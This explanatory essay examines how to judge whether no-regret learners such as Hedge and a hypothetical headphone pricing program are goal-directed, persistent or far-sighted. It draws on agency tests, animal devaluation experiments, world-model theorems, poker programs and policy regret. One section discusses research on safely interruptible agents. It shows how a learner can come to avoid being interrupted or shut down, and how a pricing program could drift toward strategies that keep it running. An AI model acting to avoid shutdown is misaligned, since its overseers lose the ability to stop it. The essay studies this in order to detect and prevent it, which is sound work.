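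Their method can also identify what a system is pursuing. Suppose the headphone program's price affects sales, which in turn affect the profit figure in its log. If customers become more sensitive to price, the program settles on a different price. The experimenter then alters the log so that the profit figure no longer depends on sales, and repeats the change in customers' sensitivity. This time the change doesn't affect the price, which shows that sales mattered only as a means to the logged profit. The distinction between the log and the bank account matters in practice, because if the log leaves out refunds, the program will choose prices as though refunds did not exist.

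An assessor can test side effects the same way. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that shifts people's opinions. They regard its influence on opinions as goal-directed if its recommendations would change if people's opinions shifted differently in response. For the headphone program, a competition authority could simulate rivals who respond differently to the program's prices and check whether the program settles on different prices.

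MacDermott and colleagues object that this test requires labeling some variables in advance as "mechanisms", the lasting rules of the environment, and that it can classify the same mouse as an agent or not depending on the labels. For Hedge, the problem is how long a change lasts. A change that affects one late round produces no useful adaptation in that round, while a change that lasts for the whole run produces a different policy. Kenton and colleagues measure the policy after learning has settled, which strictly speaking would take infinitely many games, so passing their test doesn't show how quickly Hedge adapts.

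### Look at how it learned

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He starts from philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a system acts, rather than merely behaves, when it has learned to respond to its surroundings through internal states that track them. Butlin thinks this criterion is too broad. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned internal patterns that track pandas and lead it to output "panda", but few people would call it an agent.

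He therefore adds the requirement that a system has goals only if it learned to produce its outputs because they helped it do well over a whole episode of interaction, including by making later rewards available. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, meets this requirement because it gradually gives an action some credit for leading to a situation where a high reward is available, even if the action itself earns nothing.

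Hedge never passes credit back to earlier choices, because each round's reward for an action is added only to that action's total. Butlin writes that systems for bandit problems are not generally agents, since the state of the environment does not change and their outputs have no effects on later inputs that they could exploit. Hedge receives more feedback than a bandit learner, but the same reason applies to it.

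This verdict depends heavily on what counts as one action. If the headphone program chose among twenty pricing strategies instead of twenty prices, ran each choice for a week, and credited it with the week's profit, a strategy that offered a bargain on Monday could get credit for customers who came back on Friday. Butlin accepts that a method called Monte Carlo control is sufficient for agency, and that method also credits actions with the total reward that followed. By that reasoning, there would be a good case for calling the weekly program an agent, even though its update rule would be the same.

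Butlin also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether a system that has stopped learning is still an agent. He thinks a system that learned by reinforcement is, because its past learning explains what it does. He also accepts that a perfect imitation of that system, trained only to copy its outputs, would not be an agent. He may be right about what it is to have a goal, but his view is less helpful to a shop deciding whether to give the program access to its advertising account, since the original and the imitation would do the same things with the account.

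### Reverse the rules

Shah's test in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* counts a system as goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve the goal. He compares two perfect players of noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, searching through the possible continuations and picking the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each position in a giant table of moves. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The minimax player then still plays perfectly, while the table player loses to almost anyone.

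Hedge falls between the two. Suppose the rules of rock-paper-scissors are reversed after round 100 and the opponent keeps playing rock. Paper now loses a point each round and scissors gains one, so the 200-point gap between their totals takes 100 rounds to close. During that time Hedge loses about 89.5 points on average, slightly more than it won in the first 100 rounds. The table player would never recover, but a minimax player who knew the new rules would adjust immediately.

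The result depends on Hedge's past as much as on its design. Hedge would need as many rounds to recover as it had already played against rock, whether that was ten or a thousand. In the discussion under *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Shah describes goal-directedness as a continuous spectrum and counts a robot that gets through mazes by always following the right-hand wall as somewhat goal-directed, even though it has no model of the maze.

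A commenter on Shah's essay argues that creating the table must at least have required goal-directed behaviour. Shah agrees, but replies that the goal need not be inside the AI system. Someone wanted the table player to win, but the player still cannot adjust when the rules for winning change.

### Make the reward worthless

Animal psychologists have a more precise test of whether an action depends on the present value of its result. In the 1980s Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues began using this test, called outcome devaluation, to separate goal-directed actions from habits. As *Place vs. Response Learning* describes, experimenters train a rat to do something for food and then, most commonly, pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. They classify the action as goal-directed if the rat later stops performing it, and as a habit if the rat continues.

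The experimenters also withhold the food during the final test. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that providing it would allow new learning. A rat that pressed a lever and got the now unpleasant food could learn to stop pressing, even if the pressing had been a habit.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, paper against rock pays −1 instead of +1 after round 100. The other payoffs stay the same, and the opponent keeps playing rock. The best move is now rock, which ties. Hedge can be compared with a learner that uses the same exponential formula but stores how often the opponent has made each move. Before every round, this second learner calculates what each of its own moves would have earned against that record under the current payoffs.

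| | Stores totals (Hedge) | Stores the opponent's moves |
|---|---|---|
| State after round 100 | Rock 0, paper 100, scissors −100 | 100 rocks |
| Chance of paper, old payoffs | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| Chance of paper just after the change | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| Rounds until rock is as likely as paper | 100 | 0 |
| Expected loss over the next 100 rounds | 93 points | Almost nothing |

Both learners store three numbers, and during the first 100 rounds they had the same probabilities and the same regret in every round. After the change, the learner that stores moves switches at once, while Hedge keeps playing paper until a hundred losses have cancelled a hundred wins. If the experimenter withheld all rewards after the change, as in the test for rats, Hedge would keep playing paper forever, so its choice of paper is a habit by the psychologists' standard.

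The habit does not show up in Hedge's regret. Over the 200 rounds, Hedge earns about −5 in total, while the best fixed moves, rock and paper, would each have earned 0. Its regret is therefore about 5, well under the guaranteed limit of 21, even though it lost nearly a hundred rounds to a move it could have tied.

Passing the test has a drawback, though. Suppose instead that every result pays 0 for the first 100 rounds, while the opponent plays rock, and that the ordinary payoffs begin when the opponent switches to scissors. The learner that stores moves applies the ordinary payoffs to its hundred rocks, concludes that paper is best, and loses for most of the next 50 rounds. It finishes with about −1, while always playing rock would have earned 100. Its regret of 101 is far above Hedge's limit. Hedge's totals are all still zero at the switch, so they don't favor paper, and it finishes with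 a regret of about 11.5. Both learners have the same guarantee as long as the payoffs stay fixed, but only Hedge keeps it if an opponent can change the payoffs as well as the moves.

The equivalent test for the headphone program would be to raise the cost of each pair by $15 in a simulation, give the program the new cost, and read its next price before it records another sale. A program that stores how many pairs it sold at each price can immediately recalculate the profit, but one that stores only past profits cannot use the new cost.

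Experiments on people show how this test can go wrong. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people through repetition. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the devaluation is too weak, researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone testing software can make the same mistake if the program has a place to store the new cost but the update never reached it. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* found that devaluation gave different results from response remapping, another test for habits, so specialists do not have a settled measure.

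### If there is no objective answer

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no test can determine whether a system is an agent unless the observer first makes some choices. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that the observer must decide what counts as meeting each condition. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, unless the observer has a principle for excluding such goals.

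Hedge is a good example of their point about adapting, because we can accurately describe it either as changing or as fixed. It changes after every round if we think of it as a set of probabilities over three moves, but it never changes if we think of it as a function from the whole history of the game to those probabilities, since the same history always produces the same probabilities.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One of their objections is that goals can be specified in endlessly fine detail. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want this cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow, and we cannot tell which from its behaviour in one maze. Another objection, which applies more directly to pricing programs, is that measures such as MEG treat the surroundings as fixed. If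 two mice compete for the same cheese, the best choice for each depends on how the other decides, and the same is true of two shops with competing programs. The calculations then grow very quickly with the number of possible decisions.

Another approach is to look for goals inside the system, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) fine-tuned language models with feedback on either every word fragment in a text or only one or ten of them. They treated sparse feedback as a stand-in for far-sighted goals, and a classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell how they had been trained, even on a different set of problems. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave such traces. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying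 a network's task from its weights. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because one used internal activity and the other used raw weights. Xu and Rivera's result also shows only that the classifier detected the type of training, not that sparse feedback produces goals.

The sceptics seem right that "is it an agent?" has no answer until someone makes these choices, but once an assessor has made them, the answer can be definite. For example, after 100 rounds against rock, Hedge with η = 0.1 takes 100 more rounds to abandon paper when paper's payoff falls from +1 to −1. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same figure, whatever they think about agency. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if people state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations with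 other agents, which is feasible for a pricing program.

An assessor should therefore record what the system includes, what changed, how long the learner had to respond, and what would have counted as a response. These choices can depend on the decision the assessment is meant to inform. A shop whose costs often change needs to know how long the program will keep acting on old ones. A competition authority needs to know whether the program's prices depend on how its rival reacts. Hedge is easy to assess because an assessor can run it in any game and inspect everything it stores. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the assumptions needed to identify a goal from behaviour alone, such as full observability and perfect generalization, are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

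### The verdicts, and why they differ

| Test | Hedge | Hedge frozen after round 100 | Learner that stores moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Close call | Device | Leans towards agent |
| MEG, payoff against rock | 1.098 out of 1.099 | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| Different effects of actions | Agent | Not an agent, unless its training counts as part of it | Agent |
| Learning history | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
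| Reversed rules | Adapts after 100 rounds | Never adapts | Adapts at once if told the rules |
| Devaluation | Habit | Habit | Goal-directed |

Much of the disagreement about Hedge comes from how long the assessor waits after a change. Kenton and colleagues examine the learner's policy after it has settled, and by then Hedge has adapted. The devaluation test measures Hedge's behaviour before any new feedback arrives, when it has had no chance to adapt. Someone who watched for 150 rounds after the change would see both results in the same run.

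The frozen copy shows that the verdict can depend on whether the system includes the update rule. The copy has the same probabilities as Hedge at round 100, so MEG cannot distinguish them, but it lacks the update rule that made Hedge an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test. Butlin's verdict is the same in all three columns because neither learner, however quickly it switches when payoffs change, ever credits a move with rewards from later rounds.

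One experiment can cover several of these tests. The assessor lets the learner settle, changes a payoff, tells the learner about the change if it can receive that information, and records its next move before it gets new feedback. The assessor then restores the feedback and counts the rounds until the learner changes its behaviour. Hedge's next move is "paper", and it takes 100 rounds to change. The experiment cannot show whether the learner credits an action for rewards that arrive later, so the assessor has to read the update rule to find out.

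## Check what the learner carries from round to round

A program that sets prices every hour for ten years is persistent, but people who worry about persistent AI agents usually mean more than that the program keeps running. "Persistent" can also mean that a program's past results still affect its choices, or that it holds a plan or a model of the world for later use. A program can have one of these properties without the others. A wall clock keeps running but learns nothing, while a chess program may forget each game when it ends and still plan ten moves ahead during the next one.

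Hedge carries its scores from round to round. After 100 rounds against rock, its state consists only of the three totals 0, 100 and −100. An engineer can check this by entering those totals into a new copy of the program. Given the same opposing moves, the copy will choose with the same probabilities as the original from then on. If Hedge stored a plan elsewhere, the copy would lack it and eventually behave differently.

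Someone who knows the payoffs and the number of rounds can work out from the totals how often the opponent played each move. After 150 rounds, for example, totals of 50, 50 and −100 can only mean that the opponent played 100 rocks and 50 scissors. But Hedge cannot use this information to predict anything, so it kept playing paper in the devaluation test, while the learner that stored the opponent's moves switched at once.

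Whether Hedge has a "world model" therefore depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model. A more useful test for assessing a learner is whether it can predict what would follow from an action and use that prediction to choose. By that test, neither Hedge nor the headphone program has a model.

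### Which tasks require a world model

Nobody wrote a world model into Hedge, but a capable system might acquire one in training without anyone intending it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system must acquire one if it is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals.

Their agent receives a goal, looks at the history so far and picks an action. A goal is a sequence such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, so δ limits its failure rate relative to that policy. The world has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. It can reach any state from any other, and the probabilities that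 govern the world never change.

Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Theorem 1 states that anyone who can ask the agent what it would do for various goals can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof uses questions that work like bets. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. An experimenter tells a robot to press a button and then push the door 20 times. The robot must press green if it will aim for at most k openings, or red if it will aim for more than k. When k is 5, red is the better bet, with a 58% chance of success. When k is 6, green is better, with a 61% chance. A perfect robot therefore switches from red to green at 6, and because 6 out of 20 is 30%, the experimenter can learn how often the door opens from the robot's choices of button alone.

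A goal of twenty pushes has depth 41, and at that depth the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 10 percentage points. At depth 4,001, the bound falls to one point. A high failure rate weakens the guarantee, but greater depth can offset this.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Using goals up to depth 50, they recovered the probabilities with an average error of 0.157 from agents trained on 500 steps of experience, and 0.034 from agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. These agents had explicit models from the start, so the experiment shows that the extraction works but doesn't show that an agent without a model would acquire one. They also point out that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan.

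Theorem 2 covers goals that the agent must achieve at the next step. Even a perfect policy for these goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes. Suppose kicking the door works exactly as often as pushing it. A robot that always pushes is making the best choice whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time. An agent can achieve such goals as well as possible by knowing which action is best, without knowing how likely any action is to work. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about one-step goals while requiring agents to do well only on average, instead of on every goal.

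A myopic learner can still have a model. The learner that stores the opponent's moves considers only the next round, yet it predicts what each of its own moves would earn. A short horizon removes one reason to expect a model, but an assessor still has to check what the learner stores.

The theorems also use "regret" in a different sense. In Richens and colleagues' regret bound, δ is a failure rate relative to the best policy in a world with fixed rules. Hedge's guarantee instead compares its total with that of the best fixed move, against an opponent who may change at any time. Hedge also takes no goal as an input, so nobody could ask it the questions about the door. The theorems are therefore only an analogy for learners like Hedge and the headphone program. They would apply more directly to a "no-regret" product that also carried out many different multi-step tasks.

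*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the earlier assumptions. It allows agents that choose at random, as Hedge does, if δ is below one half. It also covers agents that cannot see the whole state but, as Cifuentes points out, the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the hidden world at all.

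Hedge's situation is closest to the one in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), where nobody tells the agent which of several environments it is in. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them. Hedge's totals do this, because 100 rounds against scissors would leave them at 100, −100 and 0 instead. Yamin and colleagues add that being able to distinguish environments is not enough to reconstruct how they work. A learner that faces various opponents therefore needs some memory of them, but it can be far simpler than a world model.

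### Let it run, freeze it or reset it

A learner's owner can decide how much it carries from one round to the next. The owner can let it keep its state and continue learning, as Hedge usually does. The owner can also freeze it after training, in line with Drexler's separation of learning from performance, or reset it at intervals so that each run starts from the same state.

The table compares these choices for Hedge with η = 0.1 over 200 rounds. The last row is a fixed strategy that needs no learning.

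| What the owner does | Reward if the opponent always plays rock | Reward if the opponent switches to scissors after round 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lets Hedge run | 188.5 | 87.5 |
| Freezes it after round 100 | 188.5 | −11.5 |
| Resets it after round 100 | 177 | 177 |
| Resets it every 20 rounds | 100 | 100 |
| Plays each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

Freezing Hedge does no harm while the opponent stays the same, but once the opponent switches, the frozen copy loses almost every round from then on. If Hedge keeps learning, its expected loss cannot exceed its regret bound, because at least one fixed move always finishes with a total of zero or more. Over 1,000 rounds, that bound is about 61 points, while the frozen copy could lose nearly all 1,000 rounds.

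The single reset does well because it happens exactly when the opponent changes, which an owner could rarely arrange. Against an opponent who never changes, it lowers Hedge's score by 11.5 points, because Hedge has to learn to play paper again. Resetting every 20 rounds repeats most of that loss each time, so Hedge earns only half of the available reward. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it is no longer a no-regret learner. With a reset every 1,000 rounds, Hedge would lose only about 1% of the possible reward to relearning against a constant opponent.

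A reset limits what can build up inside the learner, but the reset has to cover the whole state, including any log that the program reads. Resetting the shop's program also doesn't clear the rival's memory. If the rival has learned to match every price cut, its prices will still reflect how the program behaved last month.

### How poker programs handled the choice

Poker shows when freezing a strategy is safe. Many strong poker programs rely on counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which applies no-regret learning to games with many decisions and hidden cards. Because players cannot see each other's cards, a player has to use the same strategy in all situations that look the same to that player. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information set. CFR works like this:

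1. Put a small no-regret learner at every information set. Regret matching is the usual choice.
2. Let the current strategies for both sides play each other inside the computer.
3. At each information set, calculate how much more or less each action would have earned than the current strategy. Weight the result by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there, as if the player had done everything possible to reach that point. This assumption explains the word "counterfactual".
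4. Add the results to each small learner's running totals, update the strategies and repeat.
5. Calculate each side's average strategy over all the repetitions.

A player's regret in the whole game cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets, so keeping every small learner's regret low keeps the player's regret low too. Suppose that after many repetitions each side's average regret is at most ε per game, and that the first player has won v per game on average. Then no fixed strategy would have won the first player more than v + ε per game against the second player's average strategy. If one player's gain is the other's loss, the second player's low regret also means that the first player's average strategy wins at least v − ε per game against any strategy. So neither player can gain more than 2ε per game by switching from their average strategy while the other keeps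 theirs, and ε shrinks with more repetitions.

Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, used this approach to play heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) report in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that the game has over 10¹⁴ information sets and that a variant called CFR+ ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days. The result was a fixed strategy, so Cepheus learns nothing from the people it plays.

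*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) calls the game "essentially weakly solved". In the University of Alberta article *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Bowling explains "essentially" by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Even if this person used the best possible counter-strategy and never made a mistake, the results would not show with 95% confidence that they were winning.

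Cepheus therefore loses almost nothing by being predictable. But because it is frozen, it plays a beginner the same way as a champion and never adjusts to the beginner's mistakes. The method also depends on knowing the rules and payoffs in advance, and the guarantee holds because the game has two players with opposed interests, but neither condition is true of the headphone shop.

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played no-limit hold'em, where players can choose the size of their bets and the game is too large to solve in the same way. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus first solved a simplified version, which gave it a detailed strategy for the early part of a hand and a rough one for the rest. When a hand reached the later part, Libratus calculated a finer strategy during play. Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* (2017)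 describes a third module, which added to the original strategy based on how opponents had played. During the match against four leading professionals, this module worked overnight, using the professionals' moves to find gaps in the strategy and filling some of them before the next session.

Libratus therefore combined a fixed strategy with scheduled repairs. The professionals could exploit a weakness for the rest of the day, but Libratus might have fixed it by morning. The nightly break also let the developers inspect a change before it took effect. According to *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, from Carnegie Mellon University, Libratus finished the 20-day match $1,766,250 ahead in chips after 120,000 hands, or just under $15 a hand. We can't tell from this result how much the repairs contributed, because the other two modules were working too.

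Libratus also shows why a learner's planning and what it carries between rounds need separate checks. During a hand, it worked out a strategy for the rest of that hand, but it did not need that calculation once the hand ended. The overnight changes lasted, but they were improvements to its strategy and contained no aim for the next day.

### Whether a learner comes to avoid being stopped

Persistence is worrying partly because a system might learn to protect its own operation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains how this could happen in reinforcement learning. If being shut down brings a return of zero, an agent that expects a positive return from continuing can do better by preventing the shutdown, while one that expects a negative return can do better by causing it.

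In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked which learning rules avoid both problems. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it may learn to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

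They prove that some learners lack this property with a very small example. In its starting position, a learner can take a cautious action that gives a reward of 0.9 every time, or a bolder action that gives 1 and leads to a second position. It can keep getting 1 there, but an operator may step in and force an action that gives 0. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, the cautious action is worth 1.8 in total and the bolder one is worth 2. If the operator steps in at least half the time, the bolder action is worth less than 1.75. A learner that takes the interruptions into account will therefore choose the cautious action and never go where the operator can interrupt it.

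Two common learning rules differ on exactly this point. Both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next position.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the learner actually takes next, even if an operator forced it.

Q-learning is safely interruptible because the forced action does not lower its estimate of the value of the position where it was interrupted. Sarsa is not, but Orseau and Armstrong found a simple repair, which is to update Sarsa after an interruption with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. They left open whether a similar repair exists for every algorithm, including methods that adjust a policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups policy gradient, one such method, with Sarsa, but notes that a simple change sometimes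 fixes the problem.

These results are about the long run, and the theorem does not limit how a robot behaves in its first month. The learner must keep trying every action in every position, so the operator cannot interrupt it every time from the start, though the chance of an interruption may rise towards certainty. Orseau and Armstrong also modified an idealized agent that learns to do well in every deterministic computable environment, and proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible. This still matters for the wider argument about AI, because it shows that great learning ability does not by itself make a system resist interruption.

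Hedge keeps a total for each move, and after every round it adds what that move would have earned, whichever move it played. If someone forced it to play rock in every tenth round, its totals would be the same, provided the opponent did not react.

The headphone program is less straightforward because Exp3 learns only from the price it charged. Suppose $60 would earn an average of 0.4 an hour, the best other price would earn 0.3, and the program chooses $60 with a probability of 5%. The owner replaces $60 with $78 half the time, and the program skips its update in those hours. When $60 does get through, Exp3 divides the profit by 5%, but $60 gets through in only 2.5% of hours. Its estimate for $60 therefore averages 0.2, which is below 0.3, so the program gradually moves to a price that earns less but that the owner doesn't override. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted periods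 from the record is likely to introduce this kind of bias. Here the programmer can correct it by dividing by 2.5% instead.

Nothing in the program represents the owner or the act of cancelling, so an investigator who looked only for a plan to avoid interruption would miss the cause. The owner might welcome the change if $60 was a bad idea, but not if a temporary stock shortage caused the cancellations.

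Switching the program off completely has no such effect, since hours when it is off add nothing to any price's total. This changes if each choice gets credit for a longer period, as in the version that picks a pricing strategy for a week and credits it with the week's profit. A strategy that alarms the owner into switching the program off on Tuesday gets credit for only two days of sales. After enough such weeks, the program will favour strategies that keep it running, even though it still stores only one number per strategy.

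## Check the horizon: does the objective count the opponent's reactions?

The weekly version of the headphone program partly accounts for its rival's reactions, because sales lost to a rival's response within the week count against the strategy that provoked it. The hourly version counts those losses against whatever price it is using when they occur. External regret also ignores the opponent's reactions, because it holds all the opponent's moves fixed, even if a different action would have changed them.

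### A hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting therefore gives a player more points in any single round, whatever the other player does. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for playing the game repeatedly, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

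A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. To calculate its external regret, we hold tit-for-tat's moves fixed at one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Constant cooperation would have earned only 3 points against those moves, so the learner's external regret is zero. But if the learner had cooperated every time, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 300.

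External regret also penalizes the learner that earns 300. Tit-for-tat cooperated with it 100 times, and defecting against 100 cooperations would earn 500, so the learner's external regret is 200. Nobody could have earned that 500, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes the comparison as a peculiar situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's original moves while the learner secretly plays different ones.

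In this game, external regret is at least as large as the number of times the learner cooperated, because defecting in each of those rounds would have earned 1 or 2 more points against the same moves. A no-regret learner must therefore almost stop cooperating in a long game, whoever the opponent is. Against tit-for-tat, Hedge with η = 0.1 starts with a 50% chance of cooperating, which falls to about 8% by round 20. It earns slightly under 120 points on average over the 100 rounds. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2024) reports the same pattern when two learners played each other in a version of the game where mutual cooperation paid 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1. Both learners settled on defection within about 100 rounds and averaged 0.11.

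A learner judged by external regret therefore gets no credit for persuading its opponent to cooperate. It can even benefit from provoking the opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that a learner could keep its regret low by repeating an action that makes the opponent punish every action equally, because the actions it is compared with would then do just as badly.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari's alternative is policy regret, which asks what the learner would have earned if it had played differently from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. Let r_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the reward in round t when the learner's moves so far are a₁ to a_t. Then:

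External regret = maxₐ Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_t)

Policy regret = maxₐ Σ r_t(a, …, a) − Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_t)

The definitions differ only in the history to which the opponent responds. If the opponent ignores the learner's moves, they give the same number. Against tit-for-tat, they rank the two constant strategies in opposite orders:

| 100 rounds against tit-for-tat | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
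|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, against some opponents, any sequence of moves with low regret by one definition has high regret by the other.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. In Arora, Dekel and Tewari's proof, the opponent remembers the learner's first move forever. Suppose a rival starts a permanent price war if the headphone program's first price is $78, and the war costs the program $10 an hour whatever it charges afterwards. Suppose also that all prices would otherwise earn the same. If the program picks its first price at random from twenty, including $78, it has a 5% chance of starting the war, so its expected policy regret is 50 cents an hour for as long as it runs. Its external regret is zero, because the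 war reduces the profit from every price equally. Avoiding $78 would not solve the problem in general, because another rival might start a war over a different first price.

A guarantee is possible if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last m moves. Tit-for-tat has m = 1. Arora, Dekel and Tewari take an existing bandit algorithm, such as Exp3, and make it hold each action for a block of several rounds. At the end of the block, the algorithm receives the average reward as if only one round had passed. Here are the total rewards for blocks of ten rounds against tit-for-tat:

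| Previous block | Cooperate for ten rounds | Defect for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 30 | 14 |
| Defection | 27 | 10 |

Cooperation now wins by at least 16 points, even though it loses every single-round comparison. The algorithm needs no model of tit-for-tat. It still stores one weight for each action, but the reward it records for cooperation now includes most of the opponent's response. Full information about each round would mislead it, because after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, a record of what defection "would have earned" would show 50 points.

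Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each block has τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J). The new algorithm's policy regret over T rounds is then at most:

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term is the original algorithm's regret, multiplied by τ because each of its choices now lasts τ rounds. The second covers the start of each block, when the opponent is still responding to the previous block, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. For Exp3, R(J) grows as √J, so longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The best block length grows as T^(1/3), and policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). Arora, Dinitz and colleagues report that later work established that no bandit algorithm can improve on this rate.

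The slower rate makes the guarantee considerably weaker. In the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with m = 1, the regret bound for 100 rounds is more than the 300 points that constant cooperation earns, so it guarantees nothing useful. Over a million rounds, the learner comes within about 0.2 points per round of the best constant action. A longer planned run also gives this learner a longer horizon, because the recommended block length rises from 47 rounds for a million-round run to about 470 for a billion-round run.

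### Does low policy regret make a learner an agent?

A learner with low policy regret against tit-for-tat usually has to accept 3 points now instead of 5 to keep its opponent cooperating later. Much of the worry about goal-directed agents is that they will act now to influence what others do later, and ordinary Hedge's objective doesn't reward this.

An assessor can check for this with a version of the test from *Discovering Agents*. After the learner has settled against tit-for-tat, the assessor replaces it with an opponent that always cooperates. Hedge defects against both opponents. The block learner cooperates with tit-for-tat but eventually defects against the replacement, because ten rounds of defection now earn 50 points instead of 14. Its cooperation with tit-for-tat therefore depended on its influence over the opponent.

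By the services criterion that Rohin Shah described, the block learner is still not very agent-like. Its objective covers one block at a time, it cannot invent new actions, and its guarantee compares it only with constant actions. It is more agent-like than ordinary Exp3, but it has no extra machinery, so an assessor who checked only its state would see no difference between the two.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger version of policy regret, which compares the learner with strategies that can react to the history of the game, such as tit-for-tat. To do well by this standard, a learner may have to reward and punish its opponent. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both use tit-for-tat have low regret by the new definition and earn three times as much as two players who always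 defect. The guarantee again requires limits on memory, and on how much the comparison strategy changes over time. Liu and colleagues prove that without such limits, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Taking account of reactions can therefore benefit both players, although if they are two shops that have learned not to undercut each other, customers may pay higher prices. Taking them into account also matters less against some opponents. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that if both players use ordinary no-regret algorithms that respond only slightly to the latest few moves, as Hedge and Exp3 do, then both also have low policy regret. They define policy regret here by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the learner had changed only its last few moves, and a slow-moving opponent would barely have reacted to that change. Liu and colleagues object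 that this assumes away most of the opponent's ability to adapt. Both are right about their own cases, so an assessor has to find out how quickly the actual opponent reacts.

### What a strategic opponent can gain

A learner that ignores reactions is also easy to exploit. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) considers an opponent who knows they are facing a no-regret learner. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the opponent could earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other player choose the best reply. This value is never lower than what the opponent earns in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and is often higher.

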